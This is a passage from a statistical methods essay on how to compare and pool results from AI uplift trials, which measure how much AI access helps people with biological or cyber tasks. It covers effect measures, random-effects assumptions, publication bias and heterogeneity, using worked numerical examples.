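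Comparisons within a trial are safer. Gupta and colleagues also list a ratio of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4. If both models were compared with the same control group, participants gained about 38 points with Opus 4 and 17.5 with Sonnet 4. Moving the scale's zero changes neither gain, so the gain with Opus 4 remains about 2.2 times the gain with Sonnet 4.

A reader comparing scores from different trials would have to see the rubrics or set the tasks again to find out what the scores mean. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) ranks expert uplift trials as the most risk-relevant evidence on biological misuse, but notes that they are not standardised and that outsiders cannot replicate them. Even two scores in the same paper can come from different rubrics. Zhang and colleagues dropped three of the ten marking criteria from part of the virology design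 problem when grading human participants, but used all ten to grade AI models working alone. They warned that a strict comparison would require regrading. Without that warning, readers could not have known that the rubrics differed, because both sets of scores run from 0 to 1.

### Dividing by the spread of scores

The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, so it does not depend on where the scale's zero is. Subtracting 0.20 from every score changes neither the gap nor the standard deviation, and multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the result stays the same. Higgins and colleagues describe this measure as one for trials that assess the same outcome with different instruments, such as several questionnaires for depression. Two rubrics for the same kind of plan might seem to fit that description.

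The disadvantage is that the standard deviation depends on who took part. Suppose AI access adds 0.20 to everyone's score. In a group of very similar students with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standardised mean difference is 2. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of 0.25, it is 0.8, although everyone benefited equally. Even a group with a single label, such as "novices", can be varied. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about half of the novices came from biological fields, a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

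Inconsistent grading also makes the measure smaller. If participants' true scores and the grading errors each have a standard deviation of 0.15, the observed standard deviation is about 0.21, because the variances add. A gain of 0.20 is then 0.94 standard deviations instead of 1.33. Using more graders per plan would reduce the error and so increase the apparent uplift.

Floor and ceiling effects distort the standardized mean difference further. On a very hard task, most of the control group might score close to zero, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose the AI group has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Glass's delta, which divides the difference in means by the control group's standard deviation, is then 4. Hedges' g, the version used in Cochrane reviews, divides by the pooled standard deviation of both groups and is about 1.1. If a report gives an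 effect "in standard deviations" without naming the version, readers can't tell which was used.

Small trials also estimate the spread of scores poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, reports in *Human uplift trials* (2025) that Anthropic's planning trial had 8 to 10 people per group. With nine people in each of two groups and roughly bell-shaped scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 25% below the estimate to about 50% above it.

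The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has criticised standardised effects in general because they mix the size of an effect with the spread of scores among the people studied. The usual reply is that raw differences on arbitrary scales cannot be averaged, so dividing by the spread is better than nothing. Higgins and colleagues accept the measure, assuming that standard deviations differ because the scales differ and not because the people do. Where that assumption is doubtful, they suggest dividing by a standard deviation from a large outside group that took the same test.

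Greenland's objection is especially strong for uplift trials, because the teams deliberately recruit different populations, from English graduates to virologists. The outside group would solve this problem only if its members had done the same task under the same rubric, and only the developer could arrange that when tasks are redacted.

Borrowing a missing standard deviation from another trial is also risky. If the borrowed figure is too large, the standardised mean difference comes out too small. A medical reviewer might consider that suitably cautious, but in a safety assessment, understating uplift is the more dangerous mistake. Higgins and colleagues advise against borrowing when most of the trials lack standard deviations, as would be the case in a pool of Anthropic's headline results.

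### Pass marks and partial credit

A success rate measures how many people finish a task, while an average score under a partial-credit rubric measures how far people get. In Hong's laboratory trial, the two measures ranked the groups in opposite order on molecular cloning (assembling DNA), because the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. In the chat logs, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why the group lost its lead at the last step.

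Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even without success, because people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible if they ran out of time. But if the last step requires something AI access does not provide, people could keep getting closer without ever finishing. A reviewer would have to know the steps to judge which is more likely. A written plan poses the same problem, because it could earn most of the marks and still contain a fatal error.

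A success rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and AI access raises the average from 0.50 to 0.65, then with a pass mark of 0.50 the share who pass rises from 50% to 84%, a risk ratio of 1.7. With a pass mark of 0.80, it rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, a risk ratio of 7. Two teams with identical scores could therefore publish risk ratios that differ fourfold because they chose different pass marks.

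Three of Zhang's multiple-choice tests had a pass mark in effect, because participants had to select every correct statement from a list of between 4 and 10, and the main score gave no credit for a nearly perfect selection. Suppose that people judge 60% of statements correctly without AI access and 80% with it, a ratio of 1.33, and that each judgement is independent. On a list of four, the chance of getting them all right rises from 13% to 41%, a ratio of 3.2. On a list of ten, it rises from 0.6% to 10.7%, a ratio of about 18. The AI group also did better when Zhang and colleagues scored answers by how many changes it would take to correct them, so the scoring rule affects the size of their result but not its direction.

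### Conversions and limits at each level of disclosure

The table shows what a reviewer can calculate for a trial in which AI access helped, so the ratios are above 1 and the differences are above 0. It leaves out standard errors.

| What the report publishes | What a reviewer can calculate |
|---|---|
| Every participant's rubric score | Ratio of mean scores, standardised mean difference, and success rates at any pass mark |
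| Successes and participants in each group | Risk ratio, odds ratio and risk difference |
| One of those three measures, with the control rate | The other two |
| Risk ratio (RR) only | Odds ratio is at least RR; risk difference is at most 1 − 1/RR |
| Odds ratio (OR) only | Risk ratio is between 1 and OR; risk difference is at most (√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1) |
| Risk difference (D) only | Risk ratio is at least 1 / (1 − D); odds ratio is at least [(1 + D) / (1 − D)]² |
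| Both average scores and the standard deviation | Ratio of mean scores and standardised mean difference |
| Both average scores only | Ratio of mean scores, and a lower limit on the standardised mean difference |
| Ratio of mean scores only | An upper limit on the gain, if the scale starts at zero and has a known maximum |

Converting between success rates and scores requires an assumption about how individual scores are distributed. A common formula multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55 to get an approximate standardised mean difference. In the bell-shaped example above, where the true value is 1, the formula gives 0.92 for the lower pass mark and 1.15 for the higher one. It would be less accurate if many scores were clustered at zero. Success rates are very hard to infer from average scores alone. If the average is 0.64, the share of participants scoring 0.80 or more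 could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

For Mythos Preview, the two averages set a lower limit on the standardised mean difference. Scores between 0 and 1 with averages of 0.64 and 0.37 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.48, so the gap of 0.27 is at least about 0.55 standard deviations. Because the difference was statistically significant, the limit rises to about 0.7 if the 33 biologists were in two groups of nearly equal size. There is no upper limit, because the scores within each group could have been very close together.

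The public summary of RAND's cyber trial gives an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest attack chain but no control rate. The control rate can't have been above 82%, so the risk ratio was at least 1/0.82, or 1.22. The odds ratio was at least (1.18/0.82)², or about 2.07. The published estimate implies that AI access at least doubled the novices' odds of success, whatever the control rate was. The 18-point estimate is uncertain, so a reviewer should apply the same formulas to both ends of the confidence interval if RAND's full report gives one.

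The limits can be much looser. If Zhang and colleagues had published just the odds ratio of 4.16, readers would know only that the gain was between 0 and 34 percentage points. The adjusted success rates they also published show a gain of about 12.

A rough range for the control rate can replace the exact figure, but only on hard tasks. If a developer published a risk ratio of 1.5 and disclosed that fewer than 10% of the control arm succeeded, the odds ratio would be between 1.50 and 1.59, and the gain would be less than 5 percentage points. If the developer instead disclosed a control rate between 50% and 60%, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 6.

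## What a random-effects average assumes about unseen tasks

Suppose a reviewer has an uplift and a standard error for every trial, all in the same units. The reviewer can use a random-effects model to interpret the average of those uplifts, but only under assumptions about how the tasks are related and how the results reached the reviewer. Redaction makes most of these assumptions hard to check.

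### The model

For each trial, numbered i, the random-effects model says that

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the observed effect and θᵢ is the true effect, the uplift the trial would have found with unlimited participants. The sampling error, eᵢ, has a variance equal to the standard error squared. Each θᵢ is drawn from a distribution, usually a normal one, with mean μ (mu) and variance τ² (tau-squared). The pooled result estimates μ, and τ² describes how much the true effects differ between trials.

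Under this model, a trial's weight is one divided by the sum of its own variance and τ². In the invented example, trial A measured an uplift of 20 points with a standard error of 10, and trial B measured 5 points with a standard error of 5. If τ is zero, trial A gets 20% of the weight and the pooled uplift is 8 points. If τ is 10 points, the variances become 200 and 125, trial A's share rises to 38%, and the pooled uplift is 10.8 points with a standard error of 8.8. As τ grows, the pooled uplift approaches the simple average of 12.5. τ therefore affects both the average and its uncertainty, and it is hard to estimate from a handful of trials.

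How well μ predicts the uplift on any one task also depends on τ. If μ is 11 points and τ is 10, about 95% of the true uplifts lie between −9 and 31 points. The confidence interval for μ does not show this spread. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates this with eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no sign of differing by more than chance, and 80 invented studies with widely varying effects. The random-effects analysis gives both sets the same mean and standard error.

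### Exchangeability

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter call it a misinterpretation to explain the model, as people often do, as a random sample of trials from a larger set of possible trials, because researchers design each study in the light of earlier ones. In the traditional account, the effects, rather than the studies, are drawn from an imaginary universe of similar effects, though Higgins and colleagues accept that no such universe exists. Uplift researchers also choose their tasks deliberately, looking for ones that represent a feared route to harm, that volunteers can attempt safely and that fit the budget.

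Exchangeability offers a justification that doesn't involve sampling. It is the judgement, made before seeing the results, that nothing known distinguishes one trial's true effect from another's. A reader who makes this judgement about three trials considers true uplifts of 5, 10 and 30 points as likely as 30, 5 and 10. The reader can expect the effects to differ, but has no reason to expect any particular trial to have the largest.

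The idea comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probability as a degree of belief. He had worked it out by 1930, according to a summary of Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, and developed it in *La prévision* (1937). Someone tossing a bent coin may think the order of heads and tails carries no information. De Finetti showed that this person, to be consistent, must reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. That chance is the share of heads there would be if the tossing never stopped.

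Under a more general form of the same theorem, a reader who judges the trials' true effects exchangeable must treat them as independent draws from one unknown distribution, as the random-effects model does. The theorem does not imply that this distribution is normal, so normality is an extra assumption. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter see it as a substantial philosophical advantage that this reasoning requires no account of how the effects were sampled.

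But the theorem needs an endless series. This is harmless with a coin, because everyone knows what another toss would be. In uplift trials, μ is the average true effect over an endless series of further tasks that the reader would judge in the same way, so the reader can't say what μ means without knowing what would count as a further task.

### Whether not knowing the tasks is enough

Redaction seems to make the exchangeability assumption easier to satisfy. A reader who knows only that four trials each set a "biological planning task" has no reason to expect a larger uplift in one than in another, and so may treat the four as exchangeable and pool them. By this argument, the case for pooling gets stronger as a developer publishes less.

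The argument is sound as an account of the reader's uncertainty. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter say that exchangeability reflects a degree of prior ignorance. If the reader had to forecast the uplift in a fifth trial with the same description, the average of the first four would be a sensible starting point.

The average is misleading when it is taken as a fact about a class of tasks. Suppose AI access adds 30 points on tasks that mainly involve finding information and nothing on tasks that mainly involve manual skill. If two of the four trials are of each kind and all are equally precise, the pooled uplift is 15 points, which is not the uplift on any of the tasks. An evaluator who knows that the fifth task mainly involves manual skill would forecast zero. If developers then run three manual trials for every information trial, the long-run average will be 7.5 points, even though AI access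 helps as much as before on every task. The reader's μ depends on how developers choose tasks, which the reader doesn't know.

Reviewers who pool medical trials also rarely know in advance which trial will show the larger effect, but they have usually read what each trial did. If they still cannot rank the likely effects, that is some evidence that the trials are similar. A reader's inability to rank redacted trials does not provide this evidence, because the reader has not seen the tasks.

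The random-effects average describes what someone who hasn't seen the tasks should believe, so people who have seen them can't simply adopt it. These people include developers' safety teams and sometimes government testers, who are also the most involved in deciding how to release a model.

Even outsiders usually know too much about the trials to treat their effects as fully exchangeable. They can see that one trial recruited novices and another biologists with PhDs, or that one took place in a laboratory and another on paper. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter say that exchangeability is not appropriate if the analyst believes a particular feature matters, although the effects may be exchangeable after allowing for that feature. A reviewer could, for example, pool the novice trials separately. But separating biology from cyber, novices from experts, and practical from written work gives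 eight categories, and the earlier comparison of what each team published included only eight trials.

The amount of redaction is a known difference between trials. Under the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, researchers may publish less when a model has crossed a capability threshold. A reader who knows this might reasonably expect a larger uplift from a trial with almost no public detail than from one with a full description, and so should not treat the two as exchangeable, even without having seen either task.

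### Averaging only the included trials

*A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis* (Rice, Higgins and Lumley, 2018) uses the fixed-effects model (plural), which covers only the trials in hand and so doesn't assume an imaginary universe of trials. The model allows their true effects to be completely unrelated.

Each trial's weight is proportional to its number of participants times the statistical information each one contributes. In the invented example, trial B has 3.5 times as many participants as trial A (280 versus 80), and each contributes about 1.14 times as much information, so trial B gets four times the weight. The pooled uplift of 8 points therefore estimates the uplift in a combined population made up mostly of trial B's participants doing trial B's task. That estimate is valid whether or not the two trials' true effects differ.

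This works well in Rice and colleagues' genetic example, where six studies measured how blood pressure varies with a particular gene variant. The fixed-effects and random-effects averages are almost identical (−0.45 and −0.44), but the random-effects estimate has more than twice the variance. A geneticist interested in these six populations can use the more precise fixed-effects average. Everyone also knows that it describes the average difference in blood pressure for each extra copy of the variant.

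In slides titled *A re-appraisal of fixed effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice and colleagues recommend asking what question an analysis answers instead of whether its model is true. For redacted uplift trials, a fixed-effects average would estimate how much AI access helped on these particular tasks, weighted by participants and information. This is a definite quantity, but readers cannot tell which tasks it covers, and it does not predict the effect on any other task.

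In *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches*, Stevens also objects that the variances of whichever studies a reviewer finds define the quantity being estimated, so the reviewer cannot fully specify it in advance. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much this can matter. If its results for the main outcome and for cell culture had come from two separate trials, measuring uplift in percentage points would give the main outcome about four times as much weight as cell culture, because success rates near zero have small variances. Using log odds would give the main outcome about a quarter as much weight as cell culture, so the choice of effect measure would determine which task the average mostly describes.

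A reviewer who can see the tasks can notice this and choose different weights, such as equal weight for each task or more weight for tasks that resemble an attack. If the tasks are redacted, a reviewer can still weight them equally but has no basis for judging which ones resemble an attack.

A critical reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *What am I missing and what will this paper likely lead researchers to think* (2017), attributes the fixed-effects approach to a reluctance to use informative priors for how much effects vary. An informative prior is an assumption about which values are plausible, stated before looking at the results. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter suggest basing such a prior on the variation found in earlier, similar meta-analyses. This is good advice in medicine, which has thousands of them. Uplift research has no comparable collection, and a reviewer would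 have to know something about the tasks to decide which medical or educational meta-analyses were similar.

### A pooled analysis of five published tasks

Hong and colleagues ran a small random-effects analysis within their own laboratory trial, and readers can examine its assumptions because the tasks are public. The team decided afterwards to combine the evidence from all five tasks because so few participants completed the main sequence. The observed risk ratios were 1.05 for pipetting, 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for molecular cloning, 1.54 for virus production and 1.58 for measuring RNA.

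Their statistical model allowed for differences in participants' skill and task difficulty, and treated the effects of AI access on the five tasks as draws from a shared distribution. This produces partial pooling, which pulls each task's estimate towards the overall average and pulls imprecise estimates furthest. In the invented trials, if τ is 10 points, trial A's estimate moves halfway towards the pooled uplift of 10.8, from 20 to about 15. Trial B's estimate is more precise, so it moves only a fifth of the way, from 5 to about 6.

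Partial pooling reversed the apparent direction of the trial's main result. The observed risk ratio for completing the main sequence was 0.79, based on nine successes. The model estimated 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Nine successes provide little information, so the estimate relies heavily on the rest of the data on the individual tasks. Whether it should depends on whether AI access has similar effects across the five tasks.

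Molecular cloning gives a reason to doubt this assumption. The main sequence could not be completed without it, the AI group did slightly worse at it, and the language models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences for it. A reader who thinks this makes cloning different would not want to pull its estimate towards those for pipetting and measuring RNA.

The data do not settle whether task effects should be modelled as related. Hong and colleagues compared models by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out when fitting it. The model with partial pooling scored slightly better (−309.0) than an otherwise similar model with unrelated task effects (−310.8). They report that the overall estimate stayed broadly similar under all four models they tried, but the estimates for individual tasks did not.

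Hong and colleagues also used the model to predict the effect for new participants on a new task. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, for a "typical" reverse genetics task (one involved in making a virus from its known genetic sequence). They conclude that the average uplift on such tasks is probably modest and that effects above 2.6 times are unlikely.

"Typical" here means typical of the distribution from which the five tasks supposedly come. Trying several models does not test this assumption, because every model uses the same five tasks. Readers can still question it because they know what the tasks were. Pipetting is a basic skill in almost any biology laboratory, and the RNA in the last task had nothing to do with the virus. The control group's success rates ranged from about 7% for measuring RNA to about 78% for pipetting, so it is unclear how hard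 a typical task would be. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. A reader who considers pipetting irrelevant can remove it and repeat a simpler version of the analysis, because the success counts can be calculated from the published figures.

Another problem is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. In the AI arm, 53 people qualified and 14 of them succeeded at virus production, while in the control arm 42 qualified and 9 succeeded. The risk ratio of 1.54 for virus production is the product of 1.25 for qualifying and 1.23 for succeeding after qualifying. About half of the apparent uplift in virus production is therefore uplift in cell culture, which the pooled analysis has already counted. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants' freedom to choose tasks, the prerequisites and the staggered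 release dates prevent them from cleanly isolating the effect of AI access on any single task.

If the team had disclosed only that five laboratory tasks gave a typical risk ratio of 1.42, readers could not have made any of these objections, because they would not have known that one task was pipetting or that success on one task gave access to another. Many would probably have taken "typical" to mean typical of whatever attack they had in mind.

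### Shared controls, tasks and graders

The usual random-effects analysis treats the trials' sampling errors as independent. They aren't independent if two results use some of the same people, most obviously if they share a control group. Comparing several models with a single control group requires fewer participants, who are scarce, and Anthropic may have done this with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If the control group was unusually weak by chance, the ratios for both models would be too high.

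It is possible to calculate the size of the problem. Suppose every group's average score has a variance of v. The difference between an AI group and the control group has a variance of 2v, and two such differences with the same control group have a covariance of v. Their correlation is v divided by 2v, or 0.5. If k results each have a variance of s², and every pair has a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of their simple average is

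(s² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With four results and a correlation of 0.5, the part in square brackets is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The variance of the average is 2.5 times what a reviewer would calculate if they assumed the results were independent, so the confidence interval should be about 1.6 times as wide. The four results contain as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The average can never be more precise than the average of two independent results, however many more models the developer compares with the same control group.

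A reviewer who knows about the shared control arm can allow for this, for example by merging the AI groups before comparing them with the control arm. Readers cannot tell from the headline ratios that two results share a control arm, and disclosing it would not help an attacker.

A separate problem is that trials may share tasks. If two trials set the same task to different people, their sampling errors may be independent, but together they show the effect of AI access on just one task. Eight trials that use only two tasks provide evidence about two tasks, no matter how many people took part. A reviewer who sees only a label such as "virology task" cannot tell whether two developers used the same task or one developer reused its task for the next model.

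Graders and rubrics can bias all the results in the same direction. Suppose AI access makes people's written plans more fluent, and the same graders give fluent plans 5 extra points in every trial. The pooled uplift will be 5 points too high, and adding more trials will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter describe each study's measured effect as the sum of a true effect and a bias, and note that the usual model includes the average bias in μ. They quote the statistician David Cox's warning that it takes "extreme caution" to assume that systematic errors are independent and average zero.

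### Trials that never appear

Published trials can represent all trials only if publication does not depend on the results. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published for proprietary or security reasons. This sample may understate how much stays private, because only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

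Uplift trials can go unpublished because they found too little uplift or too much, so the published average could be too high or too low. A journal may prefer a trial that found large uplift to one that found none, while a developer may withhold a trial that found large uplift because it wants to show that its model is safe to release.

Suppose six trials of equal size find uplifts of 0, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 20 points, an average of 10. If security reviewers withhold the 20-point trial, the published average is 8. If instead the team that found no uplift never writes up its trial, the published average is 12. If both happen, the average is 10 again, but the four remaining uplifts range only from 5 to 15 points, so a reviewer would get the right average by luck and underestimate how much uplift varies.

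Medical reviewers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its precision. Precise results should lie close to the average and imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one corner of the funnel will be empty, and some methods use this asymmetry to correct the average. Eight trials are too few for this check, and it can fail even with many. If small trials with weak results and small trials with alarming ones are both missing, the plot may still look symmetrical, and these methods would not correct the average.

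The funnel plot can also be asymmetric when every trial is public. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter mention that a study's size may be related to other features, such as its quality. In uplift research, trials with experts may be smaller because experts are hard to recruit, and experts may gain less from AI access because they already know more. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would also be among the imprecise results on a log-odds scale, despite its 153 participants, because so few of them succeeded at the main outcome.

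Corrections for publication bias can be large where there are far more results. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a reanalysis of 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect of a new, similar study, ran from −1.521 to 1.908, so even the corrected average is a poor guide to what AI will do in a particular classroom.

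Dividing a pooled uplift estimate by three on this basis would be a mistake, because the right correction for uplift trials might be upwards.

Readers need to know how many trials are missing to calculate even roughly how much those trials could change the average. Suppose 13 published trials have an average uplift of 10 points, with each trial counting equally, and readers know that three others exist. If the missing trials averaged 40 points, the average for all 16 would be 15.6 points. If they averaged zero, it would be 8.1.

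## Estimating heterogeneity from a few trials with hidden moderators

A random-effects average depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, and a reviewer normally has to estimate it from the trials being pooled. A few trials give only a very rough estimate. If the tasks are redacted, the reviewer also can't tell what makes the effects vary.

### Q, I² and τ² in five invented trials

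Suppose five uplift trials report log risk ratios (natural logarithms of the risk ratio) of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, each with a standard error of 0.4. The risk ratios run from 1.11 to 4.06. The trials get equal weight because they are equally precise. The average log risk ratio is 0.64, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.90.

The statistic Q measures how far the results scatter around their average, relative to their standard errors:

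Q = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / sᵢ²

Here yᵢ is a trial's result, sᵢ is its standard error and ȳ is the inverse-variance average. The squared distances from ȳ, which is 0.64, are 0.2916, 0.1156, 0.0196, 0.0676 and 0.5776, and they sum to 1.072. Each trial has a standard error of 0.4, so dividing by 0.4², or 0.16, gives a Q of 6.70. If all five trials had the same true effect, Q would average 4, its degrees of freedom (the number of trials minus one). Chance alone would then produce a Q of 6.70 or more about 15% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

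I² is the estimated share of the observed variation that is not sampling error. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of recent methods, gives the usual formula, in which k is the number of trials:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative

For the five trials, I² is (6.70 − 4) / 6.70, or 40%.

The DerSimonian-Laird method estimates τ² by setting the expected value of Q equal to its observed value. The expected value is (k − 1) + τ²C, where C = Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ and each wᵢ is one divided by the trial's variance. In the example, every wᵢ is 6.25 and C is 25, so τ² is (6.70 − 4) / 25, or 0.108, and τ is about 0.33. When Q is below k − 1, the formula gives a negative number, and the method sets the estimate to zero.

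Cochrane now recommends restricted maximum likelihood (REML) and has made it the default in RevMan, its review software. REML finds the τ² that makes the observed scatter most likely, after correcting for the fact that the average is estimated from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood lacks this correction and would give 0.054 here, half of REML's 0.108. When all the standard errors are equal, as they are here, REML and DerSimonian-Laird both subtract the sampling variance (0.16) from the variance of the five results (0.268). With unequal standard errors, the two estimates usually differ.

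### The average and the next trial

Adding τ² to the sampling variance gives each trial a total variance of 0.268, so the average has a standard error of √(0.268 / 5), or 0.23. The pooled risk ratio is 1.90, and the conventional 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way on the log scale, runs from 1.20 to 2.99.

That interval treats τ² as if it were known to be exactly 0.108. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* warns that estimates of τ² are often imprecise, especially with few studies, and that the standard method ignores this. The Hartung-Knapp method makes two changes. It recalculates the squared standard error of the average as

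Σ vᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / [(k − 1) Σ vᵢ]

where μ̂ is the pooled estimate and vᵢ is one divided by the trial's total variance. It also replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 2.78 for five trials. In the example the standard error stays at 0.23, so only the multiplier changes, and the interval widens to 1.00 to 3.61.

Brini and Leung recommend Hartung-Knapp over DerSimonian-Laird, but a reviewer can use both, because DerSimonian-Laird estimates τ² and Hartung-Knapp puts a confidence interval around the average. Critics usually object to using DerSimonian-Laird with the conventional interval. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) say in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* that this combination often leads to the wrong rate of false positives.

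Before rounding, the lower end of the Hartung-Knapp interval is 0.997, so the pooled uplift just misses statistical significance. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from these five trials, but the interval is also consistent with AI access more than tripling the success rate.

An estimate of zero for τ² can also make the interval misleadingly narrow. Cochrane recommends the Hartung-Knapp interval when there are more than two studies and τ² is above zero, but the conventional interval when τ² is zero. If the fifth trial's log risk ratio had been 1.06 instead of 1.40, Q would be 4.05, τ² would be just above zero, and the Hartung-Knapp interval would run from 1.08 to 2.92. If it had been 1.05, Q would be 3.99, τ² would be zero, and the recommended interval would narrow to 1.25 to 2.51. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) examine a modified version of Hartung-Knapp that avoids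 this jump in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*. It keeps the larger multiplier and uses the conventional standard error whenever the Hartung-Knapp one is smaller.

A reader who wants to know what another trial might find needs a prediction interval. A common formula is

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution. With k − 2 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, and the interval for the five trials runs from a risk ratio of 0.53 to 6.8. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan* uses k − 1 degrees of freedom when the reviewer has chosen Hartung-Knapp, which gives 0.62 to 5.8. On either version, AI access might reduce success on the next task or multiply it more than fivefold.

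Even these ranges are unreliable, because the formula still takes τ² to be 0.108. Brini and Leung suggest reporting prediction intervals mainly when there are ten or more studies, and Cochrane urges caution when there are few.

### How little five trials reveal about τ²

The Q-profile method gives a confidence interval for τ². It adds different values of τ² to the sampling variance, recalculates Q for each, and keeps the values for which Q falls within its expected range. For the five trials, the recalculated Q is 1.072 / (0.16 + τ²). With 4 degrees of freedom, Q should fall between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. Q is 6.70 at τ² = 0, which is inside this range, and falls to 0.484 when τ² reaches about 2.05. The 95% confidence interval for τ² therefore runs from 0 to 2.05.

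This interval runs from τ = 0, where all five trials have the same true effect, to τ = 1.43. If τ were 1.43 and the average risk ratio were 1.90, about 95% of true risk ratios would lie between 0.11 and 31. The results therefore rule out very little. The corresponding interval for I² runs from 0 to 93%, so the estimate of 40% shouldn't carry much weight.

### Why a low I² does not show that trials are alike

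Cochrane cautions that the Q test has low power when studies are few or small, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the effects are the same. If τ were 0.4 and the average risk ratio were 1.90, the middle 95% of true risk ratios would run from 0.87 to 4.15. Yet with five trials with standard errors of 0.4, Q would be significant only 31% of the time, and the estimate of τ² would be exactly zero about 26% of the time.

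The three best-documented uplift trials show how weak the Q test is. The log odds ratios are 1.43 (standard error 0.24) for Zhang's trial, −0.25 (0.69) for the main outcome of Hong's, and 0.98 (1.44) for the Los Alamos trial after two attempts. Q is about 5.3 on 2 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.07. That is significant at the 10% level, which some reviewers use because the test is weak, but not at the usual 5%. The three papers show how different the tasks were. If the teams had withheld this information, the p-value might have reassured a reader.

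I² is also biased when there are few studies. von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, calculated that with seven studies, I² is too high by an average of 12 percentage points when there is no true heterogeneity, and can be too low by an average of 28 points when the true value is 80%. Small meta-analyses can therefore give similar I² values for sets of trials with quite different heterogeneity.

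I² also depends on how large the trials are. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated larger and larger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis. Estimates of τ², the variance of the true effects, stayed the same on average, while I² climbed to nearly 100%. In the five-trial example, cutting every standard error from 0.4 to 0.1 while leaving τ² at 0.108 would raise I² from 40% to 92%. Uplift trials are mostly small, so a low I² may just reflect their size.

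Finally, differences between trials can cancel out. Suppose each new generation of models raises the log risk ratio by 0.5 on any given task, but developers respond by setting harder tasks on which the log risk ratio is 0.5 lower. The trials would all have the same true effect, and the estimated τ² would be close to zero even with thousands of participants in each. But the newest model would help people far more than the oldest on any one task. A reader who saw only the results, and didn't know the tasks had changed, could conclude that newer models are no more dangerous.

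### What τ² mixes together when tasks are hidden

The true effects in a set of uplift trials vary partly because AI access helps more with some kinds of work than others. They also vary with task difficulty, the rubric, the participants and the model generation. The between-trial variance, τ², combines all of these differences into one number.

Suppose these five influences are independent and each one shifts the log risk ratio with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each then adds 0.0225 to the variance, for a total of 0.11, which is close to the estimate in the example. A reviewer who could account for everything except the kind of work would be left with a τ of 0.15, and 95% of true risk ratios would lie within a factor of about 1.3 of the average. If the reviewer could account for none of the five, that factor would be 1.9.

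Differences in task difficulty alone could produce nearly all of the heterogeneity. In the earlier example, where AI access doubled the odds of success on three tasks of different difficulty, the risk ratios ranged from 1.05 to 1.90. The variance of their logarithms is 0.09, compared with 0.11 in the current example. A reviewer who knew the control rates could switch to odds ratios and find no variation between those three tasks.

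An evaluator who knows only that τ² is 0.11 cannot tell which moderators caused the variation between trials, and so cannot decide how much weight to give the latest ones. If newer models cause the larger effects, evaluators should pay most attention to the latest trials, and the pooled average will understate the current risk. If generous partial credit has compressed some of the ratios, the latest trials deserve no special weight.

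### Meta-regression without the moderators

When reviewers suspect that some feature of the trials explains the variation, they can test it with meta-regression, which models each trial's true effect as

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ

Here xᵢ is the moderator, such as the control rate, β₁ is how much the effect changes with xᵢ, and uᵢ is the variation left over. The variance of uᵢ replaces τ². A reviewer can add more moderators, but needs a value of each one for every trial.

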